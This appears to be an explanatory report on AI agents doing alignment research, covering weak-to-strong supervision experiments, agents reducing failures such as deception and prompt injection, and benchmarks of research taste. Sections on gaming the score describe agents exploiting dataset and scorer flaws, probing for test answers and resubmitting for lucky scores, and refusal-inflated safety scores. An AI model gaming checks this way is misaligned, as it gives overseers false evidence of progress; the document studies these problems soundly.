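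arXiv's moderators mainly decide whether a paper belongs on the site. Journals and conferences have to find out whether it is any good, and for that they depend on researchers who are themselves writing more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that authors who appeared to use AI posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable authors who did not. If the same people write a third more papers, each has to review a third more as well, or papers will get fewer reviews.

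AI has also made weak papers harder to screen out. An editor could once reject some of them after a page or two because the writing was poor, but now somebody has to read the argument. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers that AI had probably helped to write.

Many reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-written, but only 1% of the papers. Detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer may have formed an opinion before asking a model to write it up. Still, a conference that collects four reviews per paper may get fewer than four independent judgements, particularly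 if several reviewers use the same model.

AI can also improve reviews that people write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the previous year's ICLR in which a model commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, for example by pointing out vague criticisms. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and researchers who compared the versions without knowing which was which generally preferred the revised ones. The experiment did not measure whether reviewers caught more false results.

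## Weak-to-strong supervision: nine agents against two researchers

Future AI systems may produce work that nobody can judge, such as a million lines of complicated code, but people will still have to train those systems. Weak-to-strong supervision lets researchers study this problem with today's models. They train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one and see how good it becomes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI smarter than they are.

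In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents far outscored two of the company's researchers on this problem. Both groups were trying to raise the same automatically computed score, so the experiment is a good test of whether alignment research still needs experts to come up with ideas.

### How a weak model can teach a stronger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to some type of question. The teacher then labelled new questions, often wrongly, and they trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers and used its score as the ceiling, a measure of how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

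A student model that only imitated its teacher would learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better, because a large model has already learned a lot before this training begins. If it can write complicated code, it has probably also learned something about whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to draw out that knowledge, and some of them can be wrong without doing much harm.

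Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the teacher's level to the ceiling:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 79.4% has recovered 19.4 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.97. A PGR of 0.23 would mean the student scored 64.6%. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher. Because PGR is a ratio, small differences in accuracy change it a lot when the teacher is close to the ceiling. One percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 here, but would change it by 0.25 if the gap were 4 points.

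When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on ordinary language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues adjusted the training to encourage confident predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task Anthropic later gave its agents.

### The April 2026 experiment

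Wen and colleagues used two small Alibaba models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The two differed greatly in ability, and a training run took less than two hours, so the researchers could practically try many ideas.

They built three sets of two-choice questions. The chat set asked which of two replies was better, the mathematics set whether a solution was right, and the coding set whether a program was right. Each set had one group of test questions similar to the training questions and another that was harder or came from different sources.

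Two of the study's researchers then spent seven days on the chat set, tuning four methods from earlier papers. One of these trains the student only on labels the teacher is confident about. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that had ready-made functions for training models and the researchers' code for the four methods. Each also received a short, vague suggestion about where to start. The agents decided which ideas to try, when to give up on one, and what experiments to run. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code that the others could reuse.

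To score an idea, an agent sent its student's answers to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. Agents could do this as often as they liked. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the nine agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

### How fair the comparison is

The agents had several advantages. They started with the researchers' code, and they were free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents also had more time. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate METR first paid the programmers in its trials, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing. The two efforts may therefore have cost about the same, but the agents made much more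 progress.

The unlimited scoring also makes 0.97 look better than it is. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were in effect developing their methods on the test set. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.80 and chance typically moved each score by 0.05, the top one would score about 0.93. Such luck could explain part of the agents' score, but hardly a difference of 0.74.

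Two people are also a small sample of alignment researchers, and they were testing themselves on a benchmark their own team had built. A fairer contest would give several researchers the agents' budget, scorer and freedom to invent, and compare everyone's best method on data nobody had seen. Wen and colleagues' result is strong evidence that agents can find good methods for this problem without an expert proposing them. It is still uncertain how the best experts would have done with the same freedom.

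### A method that models the teacher's mistakes

One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is, corrects the labels accordingly and trains the student on the corrected ones. It had a PGR of 0.78.

It first asks the strong model, before any training, which of the two replies is better. It repeats the question with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, which gives a first estimate of the answer and shows how stable that estimate is. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of question. The correct answers aren't available, so this estimate relies on clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. Finally, it combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

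In the made-up cases below, the teacher always picks reply B as better. The third column assumes that the teacher is equally accurate whichever reply is really better.

| Strong model's belief that A is better | Teacher's estimated accuracy on such questions | Combined belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 61% |
| 70% | 90% | 21% |
| 52% | 60% | 42% |

The method keeps A as the more likely answer if the teacher is unreliable and switches to B if the teacher is reliable. It then trains the student on these probabilities. The trained student is more accurate than the untrained strong model was, so the method uses the student's answers to re-estimate the teacher's errors, recomputes the labels and trains again. It runs this cycle twice. Statisticians call the general approach expectation–maximisation (EM).

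The agents found a combination of familiar techniques that worked here. Burns and colleagues had already listed one of these, noise modelling (estimating how labels go wrong), among the existing methods for learning from bad labels. Wen and colleagues describe most of the ideas as intuitive and simple but call a few "alien", including one that picks training examples partly by how densely similar examples cluster inside the strong model.

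They also say agents succeeded in many research directions that the authors had expected to fail. This fits Leike's argument that fast execution can substitute for research taste, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment, draws the same conclusion. But taste would matter more if each experiment took a month.

### What people still had to supply

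People chose a problem that suited the agents. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a task with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. People at OpenAI introduced the measure in 2023.

Wen and colleagues also had to find a pair of models with a wide enough gap and build datasets that a model could not solve with a shortcut. They checked that a student could not succeed by remembering answers from its original training. They also balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not use difficulty to guess whether a program was right. Work like this requires someone who knows how models pick up shortcuts.

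The starting directions were a much smaller contribution, but they made a large difference. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. Another was to change how much weight each training example gets. With nine such directions, the agents reached 0.97. A second team of nine agents without starting directions improved more slowly and reached a little under 0.7, almost triple the researchers' score. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

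Wen and colleagues think the directions helped by keeping the agents' ideas diverse. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models, and measured the spread with Shannon entropy. The entropy is zero bits if all nine agents work in one family, about one bit if they split evenly between two, and 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. Agents with directions stayed spread out, while those without soon converged on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

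Anthropic writes that "we prompted each one" with a different starting place, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, likewise describes a human assigning each agent its direction. It is unclear from either description whether a model helped write the directions. Either way, they were too vague to contain much expertise. Someone who knew the main families of methods, or had just read a survey of them, could probably have written something similar. Comparing directions written by experts, students and a model would be an easy way to test this.

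Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In early trials, they performed badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps from proposal to full training run. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to run a small test of an idea's main assumption before committing to it, as a good researcher would. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. These findings come from development runs, so they are less certain than the main results.

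Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". But humans also provided the datasets, chose the problem and policed the results. Clark may also overstate the value of the directions. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues on other alignment problems, agents did no better when they started from researchers' ideas.

### Whether the methods work elsewhere

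The agents had developed their methods on the chat set, so Wen and colleagues tried two of these methods on the mathematics and coding sets. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Mathematics PGR | Coding PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method's score of 0.47 on coding was still double that of the researchers' best-tuned method. This is better evidence for the agents than the 0.97, because the agents had not spent days improving their scores on the coding questions. The second-best method failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

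The trial on a production model was less encouraging. Wen and colleagues applied the method that models the teacher's mistakes to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a set of helpfulness preferences. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

The third row of the earlier table suggests what went wrong. The method can overrule the teacher only when the strong model has a clear opinion of its own, and on Anthropic's data the model's preferences between replies were too slight to give it much basis for doing so. Wen and colleagues suspect that they erred by having the model answer with a single letter, and that letting it reason first might have produced a clearer preference. Finding this explanation required people who understood the method, and fixing the problem would too.

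Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but its score of 0.78 was well below their best. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the best method would do on a production model. It was also a single attempt with one simple idea. Still, an alignment technique is useful only if it works on models that people use, and the experiment has not yet produced one that does.

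A change of data may also cause more trouble than weak labels do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports how well models predict people's preferences in data from new sources. Models trained on correct labels from one source scored on average 5.22 percentage points lower on a new source than models trained on correct labels from that new source. Replacing the correct labels with a weak model's labels lowered scores by only another 1.15 points with the plainest method and 0.23 with the best. At least for this sort of data, a method that almost completely overcame weak supervision would still leave most of the loss, so a laboratory that wants to supervise AI on unfamiliar tasks has to deal with both problems.

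### Gaming the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to the problem, by exploiting flaws in the datasets and the scoring system. None of the authors had predicted these exploits, despite working hard to prevent them, and when the authors patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The main search therefore used only the chat set, which was the hardest to game. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

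People noticed the exploits and disqualified the entries. The harder test questions would not have been enough to catch them, because some methods that exploited a quirk of a dataset also did well on those questions. People had to read what the agents had done and recognise that it didn't address the intended problem. Nobody knows how many exploits they missed, although the best method's score on mathematics makes it unlikely that its success came only from a flaw in the chat set.

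Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They did not measure this, but their impression supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. The difference in time also depends on the ideas being understandable. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only to get good scores will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

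### Is evaluation design the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues think evaluation design is becoming the key bottleneck, while Anthropic's summary says only that evaluation "could become" the core one.

Wen and colleagues' data partly contradict their conclusion. Both teams of agents used the same datasets and scorer, but the team with distinct starting directions did much better. Within the experiment, a higher score required a wider range of ideas but not better evaluation. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports a similar result from a pre-registered test of automated research in two fields, where stronger checking did not lead to better discoveries. The mix of proposers seemed to matter more, although that evidence came from a post hoc analysis.

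The conclusion is stronger when the goal is a useful method rather than a high score. Another 800 agent-hours on the chat set could have raised the score by at most 0.03, to its ceiling, and would probably not have improved results on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents lacked a score that predicted success on other data and larger models, so Anthropic suggests letting them test their ideas on several datasets and subjects while they work.

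Some of that takes money. If every idea is tested on ten datasets of similar size, the same budget covers about a tenth as many ideas, and testing on a large model costs even more. Other parts take expertise, such as noticing that a dataset rewards a shortcut or that a method depends on something a production model may lack. Wen and colleagues did not record how long they spent on each kind of work, so their experiment cannot show how scarce the expertise is. It shows that experts could not anticipate every flaw in their own evaluation, so inspecting the results afterwards is as important as designing the evaluation well.

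Deciding whether a score measures alignment at all is harder still. Bowkis and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of early automation, in which agents improve a metric while people set the targets and judge what the results mean. At this stage, they say, people still decide whether a method is merely fitting the metric and whether the experiments cover enough situations. The agents did very well, but people had already come up with the idea of weak-to-strong generalisation and with PGR as a measure. Bowkis and colleagues place inventing such ideas and measures at a later stage of automation.

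*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) adds that agents cannot simply work to raise a score when they have to choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question, or realise that an approach has failed and start again. Wen and colleagues' agents did abandon failing ideas, and they read their training logs to find out why something had failed. But they had a score that measured their progress. A researcher studying whether a model is honest often has no such score and has to decide what would count as failure.

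Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision could relieve the shortage of evaluations. If agents find a method that works across many subjects, a laboratory could use it to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project, where people can give only unreliable feedback. Work on better methods would then also produce better judges of research.

PGR can only be calculated with correct answers. Although the students in the experiment learned only from weak labels, the agents chose between methods using scores based on the correct answers. People supervising an AI smarter than they are would have no such scores and could not calculate the ceiling either. They would have to choose a method using problems they can solve, and it might not work on harder ones. Burns and colleagues guarded against a milder version of this risk by keeping GPT-4 and about half of the language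 tasks out of their experiments while they developed their methods. A laboratory could similarly withhold whole subjects from its agents, but only subjects in which people already know the answers.

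## Ten measurable alignment failures: whether researchers' ideas help the agents

The weak-to-strong experiment compared its agents with only two researchers, and nobody gave those agents a researcher's detailed idea to build on. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues compared agents with 28 researchers, then gave the researchers' ideas to new agents to see whether the ideas improved their results. This is the most direct test so far of whether agents need experts to tell them what to try.

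### The task and the score

The study covers ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks. Deception here means that a model states something it knows to be false when a user pressures it. Sycophancy means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and prompt injection means obeying an instruction hidden in a document the model was only supposed to read. The other seven are jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request disguised by its wording), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, agents had to retrain a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, to misbehave less without becoming less capable.

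Four agents first surveyed the published research and wrote a short recipe for each relevant method. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper, train the model for about half an hour and send the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It had to finish the paper before seeing any result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. The five agents shared their scores and code.

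For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. This works like PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the program combined with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three figures and taking the cube root. Some made-up results show the effect:

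| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80%, 80%, 10% | 57% | 40% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

The last method has the best ordinary average but scores zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. An agent therefore had to improve the model on every benchmark. A method also did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

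### Researchers' ideas against the agents' best

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each picked the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method and its data. They could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times to account for random variation between runs.

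The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The figures below come from Anthropic's first published version of the study. The human score is the highest that any researcher's idea reached on the benchmark, even if that idea failed the check on general abilities.

| Failure | Researchers' ideas | Gap closed by best human idea | Gap closed by agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
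| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the researchers. They did so almost immediately on reward hacking but needed 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model use at the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, not counting the processors for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

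The researchers had a serious handicap, though, because they never saw a score. The researcher with the best idea on deception called its settings "starting values to tune" in the write-up, but had no chance to tune them. The geometric mean made this worse, because a method that works on two benchmarks but scores zero on a third gets zero overall, and only someone who can see the results knows what to fix. But lack of feedback can't explain everything. On reward hacking, all five human ideas scored zero, while the agents scored above zero from nearly their first attempt.

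The agents also had far more attempts. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per failure, so it is probably too high, while the researchers had between one and seven ideas. Anthropic's summary makes the gap look larger than it was by comparing the agents' 85% on deception, which averages the best results of several runs, with the researchers' 20%, which averages all six human ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better than this group, since they may have more time, resources and incentive.

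The contest shows that an expert's untested proposal is usually less useful than a day of experiments, at least where each experiment takes half an hour. It doesn't show that agents have better ideas than good researchers do. Chen and colleagues read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them, although the contest did not test the refining step.

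### Starting the agents from a researcher's idea

The second test was fairer because everyone could experiment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with one human idea each. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. In another 30 runs, on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

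One likely reason is that the agents could already find much of what the researchers would have told them. The best human idea on deception and the agents' best method both train the model to answer a question under pressure the way it answers the same question asked plainly. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model gave in to the pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. If an agent gets this far alone, giving it the researcher's version saves little time.

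Both groups had also read the same survey of published work, so Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether human ideas help in general. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. The new proposals were therefore competing with years of expert work that the agents already had. That earlier work may have helped a good deal. With the internet cut off and the survey removed, the agents' best score on sycophancy was 21%, compared with 29% when they kept the survey. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and repeated runs differed by more than those 8 points.

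AI judges found the researchers' ideas more surprising than a typical agent's, rating them 42 out of 100 compared with 33. Agents can evidently produce more surprising ideas without a researcher, too. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal that was too predictable. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, although the resulting model did worse in a separate audit. On power seeking, the score stayed the same and the audit result improved a lot.

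The 30 runs tested the value of an ordinary expert idea rather than an exceptional one. At least ten of the ideas had scored zero in the first contest, including the power-seeking idea, which failed the check on general abilities. The researchers also gave advice only once, before the work began. A supervisor might help more by reading the results each morning and suggesting what to try next, or by identifying which of the agents' 150 methods deserved a closer look.

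### Why directions helped in April but not in August

In April's weak-to-strong experiment, the team whose agents had different starting directions did much better than the team without them. Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect on jailbreaks. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The teams with no human idea finished highest, although the differences were within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea broadened the search at first, but this effect disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three types of team were mostly proposing methods from one family.

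Chance may explain part of the April result, but there are also reasons to expect a real difference between April and August. Wen and colleagues gave their April agents code for four earlier methods but no prepared survey of the literature. Agents can learn what families of methods exist from either a survey or a list of directions, so the survey may already have given August's unguided agents most of what the directions supplied.

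Existing methods also work better on some of these problems than on others. On weak-to-strong supervision, the methods the two researchers tuned had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that settled early on a familiar approach could miss a much better one. For sycophancy or jailbreaks, the standard published approach is a good place to start. This would explain why scores kept rising across the ten failures in August while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

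The form of the advice may also matter. The August ideas were complete proposals, whereas in April loose directions had worked better than specific ideas. The August agents also ran on a newer model. To separate these explanations, someone could give every weak-to-strong team a literature survey and give directions to only half of the teams. If the directions no longer helped, a survey written by agents could replace them.

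The August result is stronger evidence on whether agents need experts' ideas, because it includes many more runs and its ideas came from people with a track record in the field. But it covers only failures that researchers had already studied closely.

### How well the agents' methods held up

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are better than those in April, when the agents' second-best method failed on a new subject.

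They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to make it misbehave. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Nobody had used these audits to choose the methods, so picking the best of 150 could not inflate these results through luck.

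The audits suggest smaller gains on deception than the benchmarks do, though the two roughly agree on prompt injection, where the audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The winning method on deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but it lowered the audit rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit, so much of the agents' effort to reach the top may have brought no extra honesty, and a modest benchmark lead over a researcher may mean little. Auditing the best human ideas in the same way would give a more useful comparison.

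The models also seem to have lost some ability. Anthropic first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, then revised this to "largely" preserved. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the capability check, which rejected a method only if scores fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. But drops in all ten cases would be very unlikely if the training had no effect.

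In the most ambitious trial, which used a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, close to the 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comparison favors the agent because it was working to improve that audit, which covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic had to align the released model much more broadly. In April, a method developed on small models had failed to produce a clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, so letting the agent search on the large model itself may work better.

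### What experts contributed instead

People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and the results depended heavily on those choices. In one trial, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). The method did transfer to a fourth test, in which the model uses software tools. Anthropic's first version shows a gain of 69% on that test.

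A larger trial on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three eight-agent teams each worked on a different benchmark, and all three improved their scores. But their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the teams had not seen. More agents or more time would not have fixed this, because the teams were already succeeding at the task they had been set.

To choose the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate. They checked that the official answers were right, that the benchmark differed from the others for that failure, and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. For 30 to 50 benchmarks, this means reading 1,500 to 2,500 items, which takes 25 to 42 hours at a minute each. This is little human labour compared with the agents' total, and it can be reused. Most of the skilled work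 had gone into building the benchmarks, which other researchers had done over several years.

Selecting the hidden benchmark took finer judgement because it had to test the same cause of misbehaviour in unfamiliar material. For example, a model may lie because a user pressures it or because someone instructed it to, and a method that fixes one problem may not fix the other. If the hidden benchmark had tested lying under instruction, a good method for reducing lying under pressure could have looked like a failure.

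Writing the rules also took foresight. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, so in several trials the researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones had closed 29%. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring entry earned 48 points and the best acceptable one earned 22. Without that rule, the agents would have delivered a less useful model with a much better score.

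Chen and colleagues also made it harder for agents to extract the test answers. In April, agents had submitted lists of answers for scoring, and some worked out the correct ones by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. In August, they had to submit a trained model, which the separate program tested on questions they never saw. An AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because agents resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that it didn't recognise.

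A badly chosen rule can waste the agents' effort. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents working on sycophancy to the simplest kind of training, the best method closed 6% of the gap, compared with 26% without that restriction. An expert who insisted on a favourite technique could worsen the agents' results in a similar way.

It is unclear how much expertise this work requires, because nobody compared benchmarks chosen by experts with those chosen by novices or by a model. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, or to failures so new or rare that no benchmark exists. They propose training a model to predict such failures and building a tool to turn a few examples of a failure into a full test. Until that model and tool exist, someone has to notice the failure and decide how to measure it before agents can reduce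 it.

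## Choosing and designing research: how models compare with experts

People had already picked the failures and the benchmarks before the August agents started work. That choice is one part of research taste, and someone can be good at it without being good at designing experiments or interpreting results. A researcher might run excellent experiments on why models flatter users when another fault is far more dangerous, or pick the right fault and then mistake one lucky training run for a fix.

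*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) argues that taste matters for automated research because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare models' taste with that of experts, and their results seem to conflict. The best model beat the experts on TasteVal but did only slightly better than a coin toss on TASTE.

### TasteVal: reaching an expert's score with less computing

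*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models and human experts on the same eight problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that models can't see the answers in training, but they published a similar one as an example. In that example, the task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model is then trained on the selection and scored on how well it predicts text in each language, with all nine weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. If each language got an equal share, the model would read the same Zulu text more than four times. A researcher has to find out whether that repetition helps or whether other text would be a better use of the space.

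To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn limited each model or expert to describing experiments and reading the reports. Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code without knowing whether its instructions came from a person. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They read up on their problem for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

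Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

They use the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a score the expert passed after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to get where the best expert got in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between problems. The average can also hide large failures. Jaffe and Sherburn use the geometric mean, so a model that was 20 times as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on another would average 2.2. Opus 5.5's average covers only seven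 of the eight problems because the model refused to attempt the other.

In other ways the comparison favored the experts. It set the best expert attempt on each problem against the average of six attempts by the model, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5.

### One set of runs, two rates of progress

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. Measured by the compute multiplier, the best models' taste doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. They also compared final scores alone, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Those scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

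Both figures can be right because early experiments usually improve a score quickly, while later ones add less and less. Near the end of an expert's 40 hours, a small gain in score therefore takes many hours of work.

A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every doubling of hours adds 0.2 to both the expert's score and the models' scores, with the expert scoring 0.8 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. Suppose also that the models' final scores double every 14.6 months.

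| Months | Model's final score | Score used for comparison | Expert's hours | Model's hours | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 14.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 29.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 43.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 40 | 5 | 8 |

The multiplier's growth accelerates sharply even though the models' final score improves at a constant rate throughout. The multiplier doubles once in the first 14.6 months, twice in the next 14.6 months and four times in the last 14.6 months, which is once every 3.7 months.

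The actual calculation is more complicated, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare some models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the results. But diminishing returns probably explain part of the acceleration, and a real change in how models work may explain some of it too. Older models such as o1 often submitted one solution and then only adjusted its settings. After 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43% of runs by the newer Fable 5.1.

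The multiplier is the relevant rate for a laboratory that is short of computing time and wants expert-level results sooner. A laboratory that has plenty of computing time and wants better results than its experts can get should expect progress closer to the slower rate.

### Is efficiency the same as taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that treating taste as efficiency leaves out the choice of problem. When they put the recent rate of progress into an existing forecasting model, the share of simulations in which improving taste alone kept accelerating AI research rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that models improve as fast at choosing problems as they do at experiments, an assumption TasteVal can't test.

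The definition also measures more than taste. A model that remembers more published methods will reach a good score sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and it found no components that weren't already in the literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether people or models are more inventive. Thinking time doesn't count towards the 40 hours, and models can think for longer without using the processor. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

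Every problem also came with a fast, reliable score. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The models were also compared with experts who could see their scores, and who would presumably have done worse without them too. Still, the models had to work out their own measure of success, as alignment researchers constantly do. Opus 5.0 often built one from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score badly.

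The experts were better at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. They usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held, and it bundled several training runs together. The model's habits did little harm on TasteVal, where a lucky result that doesn't hold up only wastes some computing time. They could do much more harm in alignment research, where the product is often a conclusion about a model, and a laboratory may rely on that conclusion for years.

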